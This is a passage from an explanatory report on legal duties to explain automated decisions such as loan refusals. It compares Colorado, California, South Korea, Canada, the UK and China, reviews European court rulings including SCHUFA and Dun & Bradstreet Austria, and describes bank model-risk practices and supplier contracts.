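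In May 2026, Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the legislature dropped several requirements, including compulsory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and a duty to take reasonable care. The new law mostly covers transparency and the rights of people who receive an unfavourable decision.

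The new law regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT) that organisations use in decisions about education, jobs, housing, financial services, insurance, health care and essential public services. It applies only if the technology "materially influences" the decision, which means its output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people or recommending what to do.

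The bank's loan model clearly meets the test when a fixed rule rejects every applicant who scores below 0.75. It probably also meets it when a loan officer makes the final decision but takes the score seriously. The law does not cover a tool that only summarises an application for the officer, or technology for preventing fraud.

Many refusals will fall between these cases, so the attorney general has to say how much influence counts as material. In his draft rules of August 2026, he asked the public to choose between two tests, as the employment law firm Fisher Phillips describes in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*. He chose one in a revised draft of 6 October. The best account of that draft is by an opponent, Crenshaw (2026), who wrote to the attorney general for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. Under the revised draft,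 a system's output is presumed to have materially influenced a decision if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision matched it. A deployer can rebut this presumption by showing, for example, that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information.

Crenshaw objects that the presumption treats correlation as causation. A loan officer who reads the whole file and reaches the same conclusion as the model would count as influenced, so the more accurate the model, the more often the presumption would apply. This is true, but the presumption only determines who has to produce the evidence. The bank can record what its officer looked at, which an applicant has no way of finding out. In practice, the presumption would make banks keep better notes on human decisions.

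### What Colorado deployers owe the applicant

The deployer must first give clear notice that it uses the technology. A prominent public notice or link near the point where people apply is enough, so the bank could put one on its loan application page.

If the decision goes against the applicant, the deployer has 30 days to send three things:

- a plain-language description of the decision and of the role the technology played in it;
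- instructions for finding out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used;
- an explanation of the applicant's rights to correct data and to have a person review the decision.

An approval can also trigger these duties if the terms are so much worse than those given to similar customers that they are likely to prevent the applicant from taking the loan.

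The Act does not expressly require deployers to give reasons. The attorney general's August draft, published as Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require them to state the principal reasons for the outcome. As under Regulation B, citing internal standards would not be enough. "Credit score and length of employment" would be specific enough.

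In some respects the draft goes further than federal credit law. If a score was a principal reason for a decision, the deployer would have to disclose it and identify the personal data behind it. In one example, a landlord charges a tenant a double deposit because a model predicted property damage. The landlord would have to disclose the tenant's risk score of 82 out of 100 and say that it came from rental history and credit score. If the system inferred something about a person, such as their social class from their job history and address, the deployer would have to disclose the inference too.

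Two short clauses in the August draft matter most for interpretability. A deployer breaks the law if it is "not able to explain" how the technology materially influenced the decision or used the person's data, or if it cannot accurately explain the principal reasons for that influence. The EU AI Act has no provision this direct. An employer that buys a hiring tool and can't get reasons out of it would violate the rule with every rejection letter, even if the letter disclosed the problem.

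The developer therefore has to supply the means of explanation. The Act requires it to give deployers the information they reasonably need for their disclosures and to tell them if it withholds anything. Under the August draft, the developer's instructions should cover, "as appropriate", how to determine the reasoning and main factors behind an individual output. The developer can protect trade secrets but must then provide sufficient information another way. The deployer only has to disclose the system details that the developer has supplied. The Act does not similarly limit the deployer's description of the system's role, so the deployer bears the risk if the developer does not cooperate.

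Lenders have simpler disclosure duties. In one example in the August draft, a creditor refuses a personal loan and sends the notice required by federal law. It need not send a second disclosure if that notice also tells the applicant how to get the system details and use their rights. On this reading, the notice would not have to describe the model's role, although the Act seems to require the federal notice to satisfy all of the state's disclosure requirements. When federal law requires no notice, the full state duty applies, as in the draft's example of a bank that sends an overdue credit card account to debt collectors after a model predicts that the customer is unlikely to pay.

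### Correction, human review and records

A refused applicant can have factual errors in their data corrected, but cannot demand that the score itself be corrected. After a data correction, the August draft would require the deployer to run the decision again with the right data and send the applicant the result. This would help the loan applicant if the missed payments belonged to someone else.

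Applicants can also ask for "meaningful human review", but only as far as it is commercially reasonable. The Act requires a trained reviewer who has the power to override the decision, considers the available primary evidence and does not simply defer to the output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the system's purpose and limitations, the kinds of data it used and the main factors behind the output. The deployer therefore has to give the reviewer some explanation of the model, even if the applicant never sees it.

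Under the August draft, the reviewer should be someone who did not make the original decision, where feasible. The reviewer could not use ADMT for the review. The deployer would have 45 days to reply with reasons specific to the evidence, and could not just repeat the system's general logic.

How much the applicant gains would depend on what went wrong. In one of the draft's examples, a landlord's system counts rental violations against a tenant but has no record that an investigation cleared them, and the reviewer has to consider the tenant's new evidence. In another, a shop's system refuses a customer a store card, and the reviewer only has to check that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold. The loan applicant's case looks more like the second example. If the model ran correctly and the data were right, the bank could confirm the refusal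 without reconsidering whether the applicant would repay.

Deployers must keep records proving their compliance for at least three years after each decision, and developers must keep their documentation for the same period. The EU AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, if he thinks a violation can be fixed, he must usually give the deployer 60 days to fix it before suing. The Act doesn't let people sue for not receiving an explanation, but they can still bring discrimination claims under existing law. In those cases, courts will divide the fault between developer and deployer. The Act also voids contract terms that shield either of them from the cost of its own discrimination, so a bank can't rely on an indemnity from its supplier if its own conduct was at fault.

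### The fight over the Colorado rules

Business groups want narrower rules and more time. CCIA, a technology industry association, asked in its *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026) for a presumption that the Act does not cover general-purpose AI tools when a person keeps full authority over the decision. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports similar requests from technology and banking groups at the public hearing on 26 October.

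Crenshaw also opposes two disclosures in the revised draft. Deployers would have to name each source of personal data, including their suppliers' sources, which he considers unworkable for companies with long supply chains. They would also have to give people their actual scores on request, which he fears competitors or fraudsters could use to reconstruct a model. The first objection has some support, since the Act refers to "types, categories, and sources" of data without explicitly requiring deployers to name each source. The second is weaker for the loan example, because one applicant's score reveals little about a model and federal law already requires lenders to disclose credit scores they used in a refusal.

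Not all the business comments were hostile. In *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026), the American Financial Services Association welcomed the August draft's use of the same response times as California.

Consumer groups, by contrast, warn that deployers could use several provisions of the draft rules to evade their responsibilities. EPIC, a privacy organisation, raised this concern in comments filed jointly with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay in October, though it also called the draft rules a positive step.

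The attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027, the day the Act takes effect. Crenshaw reports that the attorney general's office has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, but this promise is not binding.

xAI's lawsuit challenged Colorado's old law but could still delay the new one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, described enforcement as currently suspended because of the suit. However, the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page gives 1 January 2027 as the starting date, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, gave the same date on 20 November, so deployers would be unwise to count on a delay.

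### California's test of human involvement

Deployers must comply with California's rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) from the same day. The state's privacy agency wrote the rules under the California Consumer Privacy Act, and they apply to significant decisions about financial services, housing, education, employment and health care.

They cover far fewer systems than Colorado's. The technology must "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. The regulations set three conditions for human involvement. The person must:

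- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the strength of that analysis.

A loan officer who has never learned what a score of 0.62 means fails the first condition, and one who always follows the model's recommendation fails the second. If the officer meets all three conditions, the model is not ADMT and the rules don't apply.

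This gives businesses an unusual reason to invest in interpretability. A company that trains its staff to read and question a model's outputs can avoid the regulations altogether, but the people it refuses lose their right to an explanation under those rules. Colorado's law, by contrast, still covers a system whose score affected the outcome, even if a skilled officer reviewed that score. Which approach serves applicants better depends on whether human involvement improves decisions.

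When the California rules apply, the business must give people a notice before it uses the technology. The notice must state the specific purpose, and "to improve our services" would be too general. It must also describe how the system uses personal information to produce an output, which categories of information affect that output, what kind of output it is and how the business uses it in the decision. The business must also tell people how it would decide about them if they opted out. It can refuse opt-outs in some cases, for example if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

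After the decision, people can ask how the system reached its output. The business must explain the logic in enough detail for them to understand how the system processed their information, and say what the outcome was and how the output contributed to it. It may do this by disclosing the output and the parameters that generated it, but it need not reveal trade secrets. It has 45 days to answer and can extend this to 90. It doesn't have to offer an explanation when it turns someone down, so an applicant who missed the first notice may not know to ask for one.

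The loan applicant may have no rights under these rules. Although the regulations list lending as a significant decision, the privacy act exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on financial privacy. The exemption applies to most of what a bank collects for a personal loan. Zweifel-Keegan notes more generally that the scope of the underlying law excludes many automated systems from California's rules. The applicant would then have to rely on Regulation B. A job applicant whom the same bank rejected by algorithm would have a much better claim under California's rules.

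### Information about clinical prediction tools

Colorado exempts most health care organisations covered by federal medical privacy law, except when they make employment decisions. Exempt organisations must still give patients a general notice that they use such technology. A federal rule has instead focused on the information that software suppliers give clinicians.

The US health department issued the rule, known as HTI-1, in early 2024. From January 2025, it required developers of certified electronic health record software to make 31 "source attributes" available for each predictive tool they supply. These include the tool's purpose, the uses it is unsuitable for, the data used to develop it, how the developer tested it for validity and fairness, and how well it performed. A doctor who sees a warning that a patient may develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, can look up whether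 the tool worked on similar patients. But the attributes describe the tool as a whole, so they do not explain why it produced a warning for this patient.

In December 2025 the same department proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider programme of deregulation. The rule did have a weakness, since nothing obliged clinicians to read the attributes, but without it a hospital's ability to get them would depend on its bargaining power. Hospitals that want the information would be safer asking for it in their contracts.

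### South Korea's missing deployers

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's law, it sets stricter duties for a list of sensitive uses, which it calls high-impact AI. The list includes health care and judgments that significantly affect people's rights, such as hiring and loan screening.

Article 34 requires businesses that supply high-impact AI, or products and services that use it, to prepare and carry out a plan for explaining it. The plan must cover the final result, the main criteria the system used to reach it, and an overview of the training data. The business must also arrange human supervision and keep documents that show what it has done. Article 3 states the general principle that affected people should be able to receive a clear and meaningful explanation.

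Both articles limit the explanation to what is technically feasible, and Article 3 adds that it must be reasonable. This could leave the duty with little force for the models that most need explaining. A supplier could argue that it owes only a general description because no reliable method exists for explaining a large neural network. On a stricter reading, a feasible explanation includes anything current methods can produce, even imperfect results such as SHAP values. Unlike the lenient Korean reading, Colorado's August draft puts a deployer in breach if it cannot explain its system.

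The penalties are mild. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any. Even after that, the science ministry can fine a business for failing to explain its system only if the business ignores the ministry's order to comply.

The most serious criticism concerns who owes the duty. The Act addresses "AI business operators", companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it, and calls those who receive these products and services "users". Four civil society groups, including the human rights lawyers' association Minbyun, objected the day after the Act took effect that these users are the hospitals, financial companies and public institutions that run the systems. The people they make decisions about fall into a separate category, affected persons, who have few enforceable rights.

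On this reading, the Korean Act treats a bank that buys a scoring model as a protected customer. The supplier must be able to explain the model to the bank, but the Act does not oblige the bank to explain a refusal to the applicant. The general principle in Article 3 refers to affected persons but does not specify who must give them an explanation. Under the EU AI Act, the same bank would be a deployer with duties of its own.

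Other Korean laws partly fill this gap. The Personal Information Protection Act lets people ask for an explanation of fully automated decisions. The Credit Information Act lets loan applicants ask for the result of an automated credit assessment, its main criteria and an outline of the information behind it. Patients and job applicants have no comparable sector rule, and they can use the general data protection right only if no person took part in the decision.

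### Canada's rules for its own government

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, binds federal departments that use automated systems to make administrative decisions about people or to help officials make them. It has become a model for other governments because its requirements depend on how serious the decision is and because it directly addresses software that a department has bought.

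Before using a system, a department completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels according to its likely effect on people's rights, health and economic interests. The department publishes the result. For systems at the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision.

The explanation has to describe, in plain language, the system's role, the data it used, the criteria it applied, its output and the main factors that led to the decision. It should also cover how people can challenge the decision. For low-impact systems, a general explanation of common results can be enough. For high-impact systems, the department must send an explanation with any refusal.

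The Directive also requires departments to keep the right to access and test proprietary software if they need to for an audit or investigation. Private deployers rarely get this right from their suppliers unless they negotiate for it. A small bank may find that hard because it has much less buying power than a government.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making does not apply to private lenders, and a federal bill that would have regulated private-sector AI systems lapsed in January 2025. Under Quebec's privacy law, a business that makes a decision about someone solely by automated means must tell them so and, on request, give the reasons and main factors behind the decision.

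### The same loan refusal in seven places

The United Kingdom and China regulate these explanations mainly through data protection law. Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but relaxed its limits on automated decisions in 2025. Lenders can now automate refusals more freely, as long as they tell applicants about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene. Applicants can still ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. These rights depend on whether a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, much as California's test does.

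China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, allows people to demand an explanation when an automated decision has a major effect on their interests. They can also refuse to accept a decision that a system made alone. The law does not list what the explanation must contain.

The table applies each set of rules to a bank that buys a scoring model and uses it to refuse a personal loan.

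| Place | Who owes the explanation | What triggers it | What it must contain | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | The bank | Any refusal of credit, with or without AI | The specific principal reasons, usually four at most | 30 days after a complete application, or 30 days after a request if the letter only offers reasons |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | The bank | A refusal that the model materially influenced | Under the August draft, the federal reasons plus how to get details of the system, correct data and request human review | 30 days after the decision |
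| California, from January 2027 | Usually nobody, because most bank loan data are exempt; otherwise the business | A request after a decision without human involvement | The purpose, the logic, the outcome and how the output contributed to it | 45 days, or 90 with an extension |
| South Korea | The model's supplier under the AI Basic Act; the bank under credit law | Supply of high-impact AI; a request from the applicant | From the supplier, the result, main criteria and an overview of training data, if feasible; from the bank, the result, main criteria and an outline of the information used | No deadline in the AI Basic Act |
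| Canada (federal) | Nobody if the lender is a private bank; the department if the government is the lender | A refusal by a department that used an automated system | The system's role, data, criteria and output, and the principal factors | With the refusal, for high-impact systems |
| United Kingdom | The bank | A refusal without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision and how to contest it; on request, the logic involved | One month for requests, or up to three if they are complex |
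| China | The bank | A request after an automated decision with a major effect | An explanation, with no list of contents | No fixed deadline in the law |

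## How courts have ruled on explanations

European courts have decided only a few disputes about what an explanation must contain, and most concern credit scores. The claimants relied mainly on the GDPR, which places the duty to explain on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process someone's data. A deployer that makes decisions about people will usually be a controller.

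### When a purchased score is itself the decision

In 2018 a German lender refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor credit score for her from SCHUFA, the country's dominant credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

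In the SCHUFA case, a German court asked the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) whether a credit score was itself a decision "based solely on automated processing" under Article 22 of the GDPR. The CJEU ruled in 2023 that it was, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court had found that banks refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If the law treated only the lender as making a decision, the bureau would not have to give an explanation, and the lender generally couldn't give one because it didn't know how the bureau had calculated the score.

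After this ruling, a bureau whose customers rely heavily on its scores must explain them and have one of the legal grounds that Article 22 allows. A bank can't avoid the GDPR by having a loan officer sign each refusal if the officer nearly always follows the score. A bank that runs a purchased model itself, as in the loan example, calculates the score and so must explain it directly.

The reasoning extends beyond credit. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection authority compared credit bureaus with AI systems that prepare decisions for others, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. An employer whose recruiters almost always follow a tool's ranking of applicants could face the same argument.

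### A refusal over ten euros a month

The SCHUFA judgment established who owes an explanation but left open what it must contain. The CJEU took up that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case from Austria.

A mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that anything it had not already told her was a trade secret.

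The agency lost in October 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", which didn't let her understand how it had reached the score. The information she received also showed that she had very good credit standing, the opposite of what the phone operator had apparently been told.

That decision was final, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce it. The city thought the agency had done enough, although the agency had disclosed nothing further since losing. CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what the agency had to hand over. The expert listed CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the agency should also give her a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after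 hers, so that she could check this information.

The Vienna court then asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required.

### What "meaningful information" requires

The Court began with the word "meaningful" in Article 15(1)(h), which varies between the official languages. The Dutch text uses a word meaning "useful", the Romanian uses one meaning "relevant", and the German word can mean either "intelligible" or "valuable". The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so information that is accurate but useless to the person does not meet the requirement.

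The Court then reasoned that people can't properly use their Article 22 right to contest an automated decision without understanding the reasons for it. It therefore found "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision-making mechanism works and of the result it produced.

Even if the model is complicated, the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to find and understand, and the person must be able to tell from it which of their data the company used.

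A company cannot meet the requirement by handing over a formula or a detailed description of every step in the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. CK could not have contested the refusal with an equation she couldn't read. Similarly, a bank that sent an applicant hundreds of decision trees would reveal a great deal about its model but still fail the test. The standard also helps companies, since the Court cited official guidance that they need not disclose the full algorithm.

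The Court said that the Vienna court could find an explanation of a profile sufficiently transparent and intelligible if it told the person how far "a variation in the personal data" would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation.

Relying on a single counterfactual would be risky, though. The Court said only that a national court "could" accept this approach, and it didn't say which data to vary. It separately required that people understand which of their data the company used. If the bank in the loan example wrote only that a lower debt would have led to approval, the applicant would not learn that missed payments had counted against them.

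The Court also ruled that CK was entitled to see the profile the agency had actually produced for the phone operator, and to an explanation of why it differed from the result she had been given. Deployers therefore need to keep the score they used and the version of the model that produced it, because recalculating the score when someone asks for an explanation could give a different result.

### How courts weigh trade secrets

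Dun & Bradstreet had decided for itself that its trade secrets outweighed CK's right to an explanation. The Court ruled that companies cannot make that decision themselves. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see.

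The balancing exercise can lead to full or partial disclosure, but the company can't refuse to provide anything at all. The Court also held that the GDPR rules out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access when it would compromise a business secret. EU law requires the balancing to be done case by case, so national lawmakers can't fix the result in advance.

If a bank bought its model, the secrets belong to the supplier and the bank may not know them. The contract should require the supplier to provide what an authority asks for, and should let the bank pass on confidential documents. Otherwise the bank might have to break either the contract or the law.

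### The Dutch rulings on welfare fraud and drivers

Dutch courts had already dealt with secrecy and with human involvement that exists mainly on paper.

SyRI was a Dutch government system that combined data from bodies such as the tax authority, benefits agencies and municipalities to identify people who might be committing fraud. Civil society groups challenged the law behind it, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

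The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But the state had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, partly because it feared that people would adapt their behaviour. The court therefore could not check how the system worked or whether it discriminated. Discrimination was a serious concern because the state had used the system in poorer neighbourhoods. The state also did not automatically tell people when the system had flagged them.

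The judges did not decide whether a SyRI risk report was an automated decision under the GDPR. Because the ruling did not depend on that question, it shows public deployers that secrecy can make a system unlawful even when officials investigate every flagged case themselves. It is less relevant to private companies because the case concerned a state's power to combine its citizens' data.

Drivers, most of them in Britain, brought the Uber and Ola cases to find out how the two ride-hailing companies' software managed them. Some had lost their Uber accounts after the company's systems flagged suspected fraud. Uber said its staff reviewed such cases, and a lower court accepted this.

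In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely sided with the drivers. It found that Uber had not shown that its reviewers played much more than a symbolic role in the contested deactivations. The court also treated several other processes as automated decisions that the companies had to explain, including how Uber set fares and how Ola calculated a driver's "fraud probability score". It did not accept trade secrets as a reason to withhold the information altogether. In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply.

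A deployer that relies on human review should be able to prove that the review happened. In the loan example, the bank would want records of what the officer read and how often officers depart from the score. A job description that allows them to depart from it would be weak evidence.

### How German and Austrian courts apply the test

Two weeks after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Austrian data protection authority sent a circular about the ruling to the trade body for financial service providers (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). German courts soon disagreed about how far the ruling went. In April, the regional court in Bayreuth required a credit bureau to explain its inputs and their weight, rejected its trade secrecy defence and allowed for damages, according to the headnotes to *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (LG Bayreuth, 2025). The court also presumed that a company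 that pays for scores relies on them, unless evidence shows otherwise. In cases that went to appeal that year, other German courts dismissed similar claims and accepted trade secrecy as a reason to withhold the weights.

The most detailed application came in November 2025, when the original SCHUFA case returned to the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden. The only full account in English is a trade press report, PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. The woman had applied for €5,000 from TeamBank, which used a SCHUFA score designed for its loan product. She scored 85.96%, which the bank classed as "significantly increased to high risk", although SCHUFA had no record of missed payments.

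The court held that SCHUFA must:

- identify the kinds of data it actually used and say whether they included her neighbourhood;
- explain why those data help to predict repayment;
- rank the factors by their influence on her score;
- show how changes to individual data would alter the score;
- explain why 85.96% counted as high risk.

The court allowed SCHUFA to keep its formula and statistical comparison groups secret. But SCHUFA had already announced a new score that replaced more than 250 possible factors with twelve published criteria, and the court saw no plausible reason to keep the old score so opaque. TeamBank had argued that the score was only one of several things it considered, but the court found that TeamBank relied on it heavily enough for Article 22 to apply.

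The Wiesbaden court went further than the CJEU by requiring the explanation to show how different data would have changed the result, along with a ranking and reasons. The CJEU had offered the use of changed data only as one possible form of explanation. The Wiesbaden court allowed its ruling to be appealed, so its list is a cautious target for other deployers.

Austria's authority also examined two companies in a decision that the privacy organisation noyb (2025) published in redacted form. It found that one company, which calculated credit scores, had failed to explain the logic involved. The second had breached the complainant's right of access by not telling him whether it made automated decisions about him or how they worked. More than one company can therefore owe the same person an explanation. The authority dismissed the separate complaint that the second company had violated Article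 22.

### Whether people must first suffer a refusal

In 2026 the highest courts in Austria and Germany limited the right in a different way, by applying it only where a specific decision had affected the person.

The Austrian case concerned a man whose credit score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. A poor score could lead the company to automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments. The lower court thought it was enough that such scores generally played a decisive role. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), held that the possibility of harm was not enough and overturned the judgment in June because nobody had established whether the company had made any such decision about this man.

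Germany's Federal Court of Justice reached a similar view on 21 October, in four cases against SCHUFA. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the letter one claimant received. It contained a table of scores, repayment probabilities and risk ratings for different kinds of data. For enquiries from the same bank, the probabilities ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter did not explain why.

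The Dresden appeal court had ordered SCHUFA to disclose more, including how it weighted its criteria. *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that the Federal Court partly set aside all four judgments and sent the cases back. People can demand a fuller explanation of a score only after it has caused them a concrete disadvantage, such as a refused loan.

The court also made it easier to prove that a score was decisive, since courts will presume it was if a refusal closely follows a score from SCHUFA. Colorado's revised draft rules contain a similar presumption. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the court's presumption because applicants can't see a bank's internal files. But she objects that the ruling reduces a right to control one's own data to a way of limiting damage afterwards.

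Her objection has some support in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The CJEU treated the right of access as forming a whole with the GDPR's duties to inform people when an organisation obtains their data, which is often before any decision. But nobody can explain the result of a decision that hasn't happened, and the CJEU based the right to an explanation on people's need to contest a decision. On a sensible reading, everyone would get a general description in advance, and only people who have been refused would get the detailed explanation. The practical result for a bank is the same on either reading, since every refused applicant can ask for the detailed explanation.

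### Two answers to the loan applicant

Suppose the applicant in the loan example asks why the bank's system automatically refused the loan, and the bank replies:

> We assessed your application using a recognised statistical method that considers payment history, length of credit history, debt and income, giving appropriate weight to each. Your score was below the level we require. We cannot provide further details because the method is a trade secret.

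This explanation would fail because it describes the model in general but doesn't tell the applicant what the bank knew about them or how that led to a refusal. "Appropriate weight" is no more informative than the "equal weighting" in CK's case. The bank has also decided for itself that its trade secrets claim is valid. Attaching the SHAP formula wouldn't help.

The following answer, with invented details, would probably pass:

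> Our system automatically refused your loan application because a computer model estimated that you had a 62% chance of repaying, and we require at least 75%. The model used four facts about you. Three missed payments in the past two years lowered your score the most, because people who have recently missed payments are less likely to repay. Your debt payments, which take up 40% of your income, had the next largest effect, followed by your short credit history of 14 months. Your income raised your score slightly. The model did not use your address. We ran the model again, changing one fact at a time. Your score would have been 78% with no missed payments, or 76% with debt payments at 20% of your income, and we would have approved the loan in either case. With a ten-year credit history, it would have been 70%, which is still too low. You can tell us if any of these facts are wrong, send us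 your comments, contest the decision and ask a member of staff to review it.

The letter shows the applicant which data the bank used and how changes to them would have affected the result, which covers the main points in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. It also follows the Wiesbaden list by ranking the factors and explaining why missed payments matter, though a strict court might want the same explanation for debt and credit history. A competitor could learn little about the model from the letter's three alternative scores for one person. The letter would probably satisfy a court, but this isn't certain because none of the judgments approves a particular wording.

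### What the cases leave undecided

The courts haven't said how accurate a simplified explanation must be, and the CJEU set no margin of error. An explanation must describe the procedure "actually applied", so an invented reason would break the law. But the letter above leaves out that debt hurts this applicant far more because of the missed payments. It is unclear whether that is an acceptable simplification or a misleading omission.

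The instruction to rank factors has a similar problem, because a bank could choose the ranking that suits it. The letter ranks debt above credit history because changing debt made the bigger difference, but SHAP values would reverse that order.

It is also unclear how an applicant could discover that an explanation was false. The Vienna court asked whether the information must allow the person to check it against the actual decision. The CJEU said people can check their personal data under the general right of access, but it gave them no direct means of testing the explanation against the model. If the proof involves trade secrets or other people's data, an authority or court would have to examine it first, and would need the technical skill to do so.

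Courts also have to decide how much reliance on a score is too much. SCHUFA was an easy case because low scores nearly always led to refusals. A bank whose officers overrule the model in a third of cases has a better argument, but no court has set a percentage. The CJEU may give further guidance in response to another request on automated credit scoring. *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)* (Kellner and Legath, 2025), published in an Austrian banking law journal, covers that request.

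None of these judgments interprets Article 86 of the AI Act. BEUC argues that *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* should guide its meaning, because Article 86 and the GDPR provision in that case both use the word "meaningful" and the CJEU based its reasoning on fundamental rights and the purpose of the law. This argument is persuasive on how clear an explanation must be but weaker on what it must contain, since Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, while the GDPR requires information about the logic involved.

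The cases are also a poor guide to how often organisations explain decisions badly. Companies that give good answers rarely end up in court, and people who don't know that a score affected them have little reason to sue. Few people would pursue an explanation as far as CK, whose dispute over a €10 phone contract had been in the courts for more than five years when the CJEU ruled. SCHUFA alone handles about 320,000 enquiries a day, according to PPC Land. In the disputes that did reach court, large companies with good lawyers had sent people generic descriptions and defended those descriptions for years. No court tested what the claimants understood, so the cases don't show whether a better letter would have helped them.

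## How organisations produce an explanation that meets the rules

No law or judgment sets out a complete procedure for explaining a decision. Organisations have put one together from bank supervision, technical standards and research on explanation methods. Banks have the most practice, because their supervisors have long expected them to keep track of the models they use and test them. A hospital or employer that buys its first high-risk system can copy much of what banks do.

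### What bank supervisors already expect

In the United States, the current text is the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued on 17 April 2026. It replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on which banks and their suppliers had relied heavily. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, lists other documents that the regulators withdrew the same day, including 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

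Under the new guidance, a well-run bank keeps an inventory of its models and documents them. It normally validates each model before first use and monitors it afterwards. Independent experts challenge the models and have enough authority in the bank to force changes.

The bank uses interpretability methods during validation, when it checks whether a model's design makes sense. For models that are hard to assess on theoretical grounds, the regulators suggest "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models. In the loan example, a validator could compute SHAP values for a few thousand past applicants to see which inputs the model relied on. It would be reasonable for the model to rely mostly on missed payments, but if it relied on the hour at which people applied, the bank would need to find out why.

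This work is meant to protect the bank. The regulators define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so a model that predicts defaults well could satisfy them even if applicants learned nothing from the reasons given for its decisions. But a bank that has done this work already has much of the material it needs for an explanation.

The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe banking. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so there is currently no American model-risk guidance written for uses such as summarising loan applications with a language model. Banks should still decide on suitable controls for such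 tools, and KPMG (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information on these models.

Other countries' supervisors take a similar approach. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found few rules specifically on explainability. Supervisors mostly rely on general requirements for documentation, validation and governance, which a bank can hardly meet if none of its staff understand the model.

### Listing the systems and getting the documents

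An organisation first makes an inventory of its AI systems. The Federal Reserve lets banks choose what to record, as long as the inventory helps them understand the risks of each model and of all their models together. To meet explanation duties, a deployer would also want to record which decisions each system influences, which laws apply, who can override the output and what kind of explanation the system can supply. The bank in the loan example might list its scoring model, a fraud filter and a tool that ranks job applicants.

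The inventory should include simple rules as well as models. The American guidance excludes fixed rules that are not based on statistical theory, so it probably excludes the bank's rule of refusing anyone who scores below 0.75. But an applicant needs to know about that rule to understand the refusal.

For purchased systems, the next step is the contract. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that suppliers may withhold code, data or methods, but still expects banks to understand a purchased model's design, development data and performance. A supplier that has already been paid has little reason to cooperate, so the bank should agree on access before it signs. Apart from the instructions for use, it would want:

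- a way to compute an explanation for each decision, including the reference data that the method needs;
- permission to run the model repeatedly on altered records, at a price that makes this practical;
- notice of every new version, and access to old versions for as long as applicants can ask about past decisions;
- a promise to give regulators and courts the details that the supplier keeps secret from the bank.

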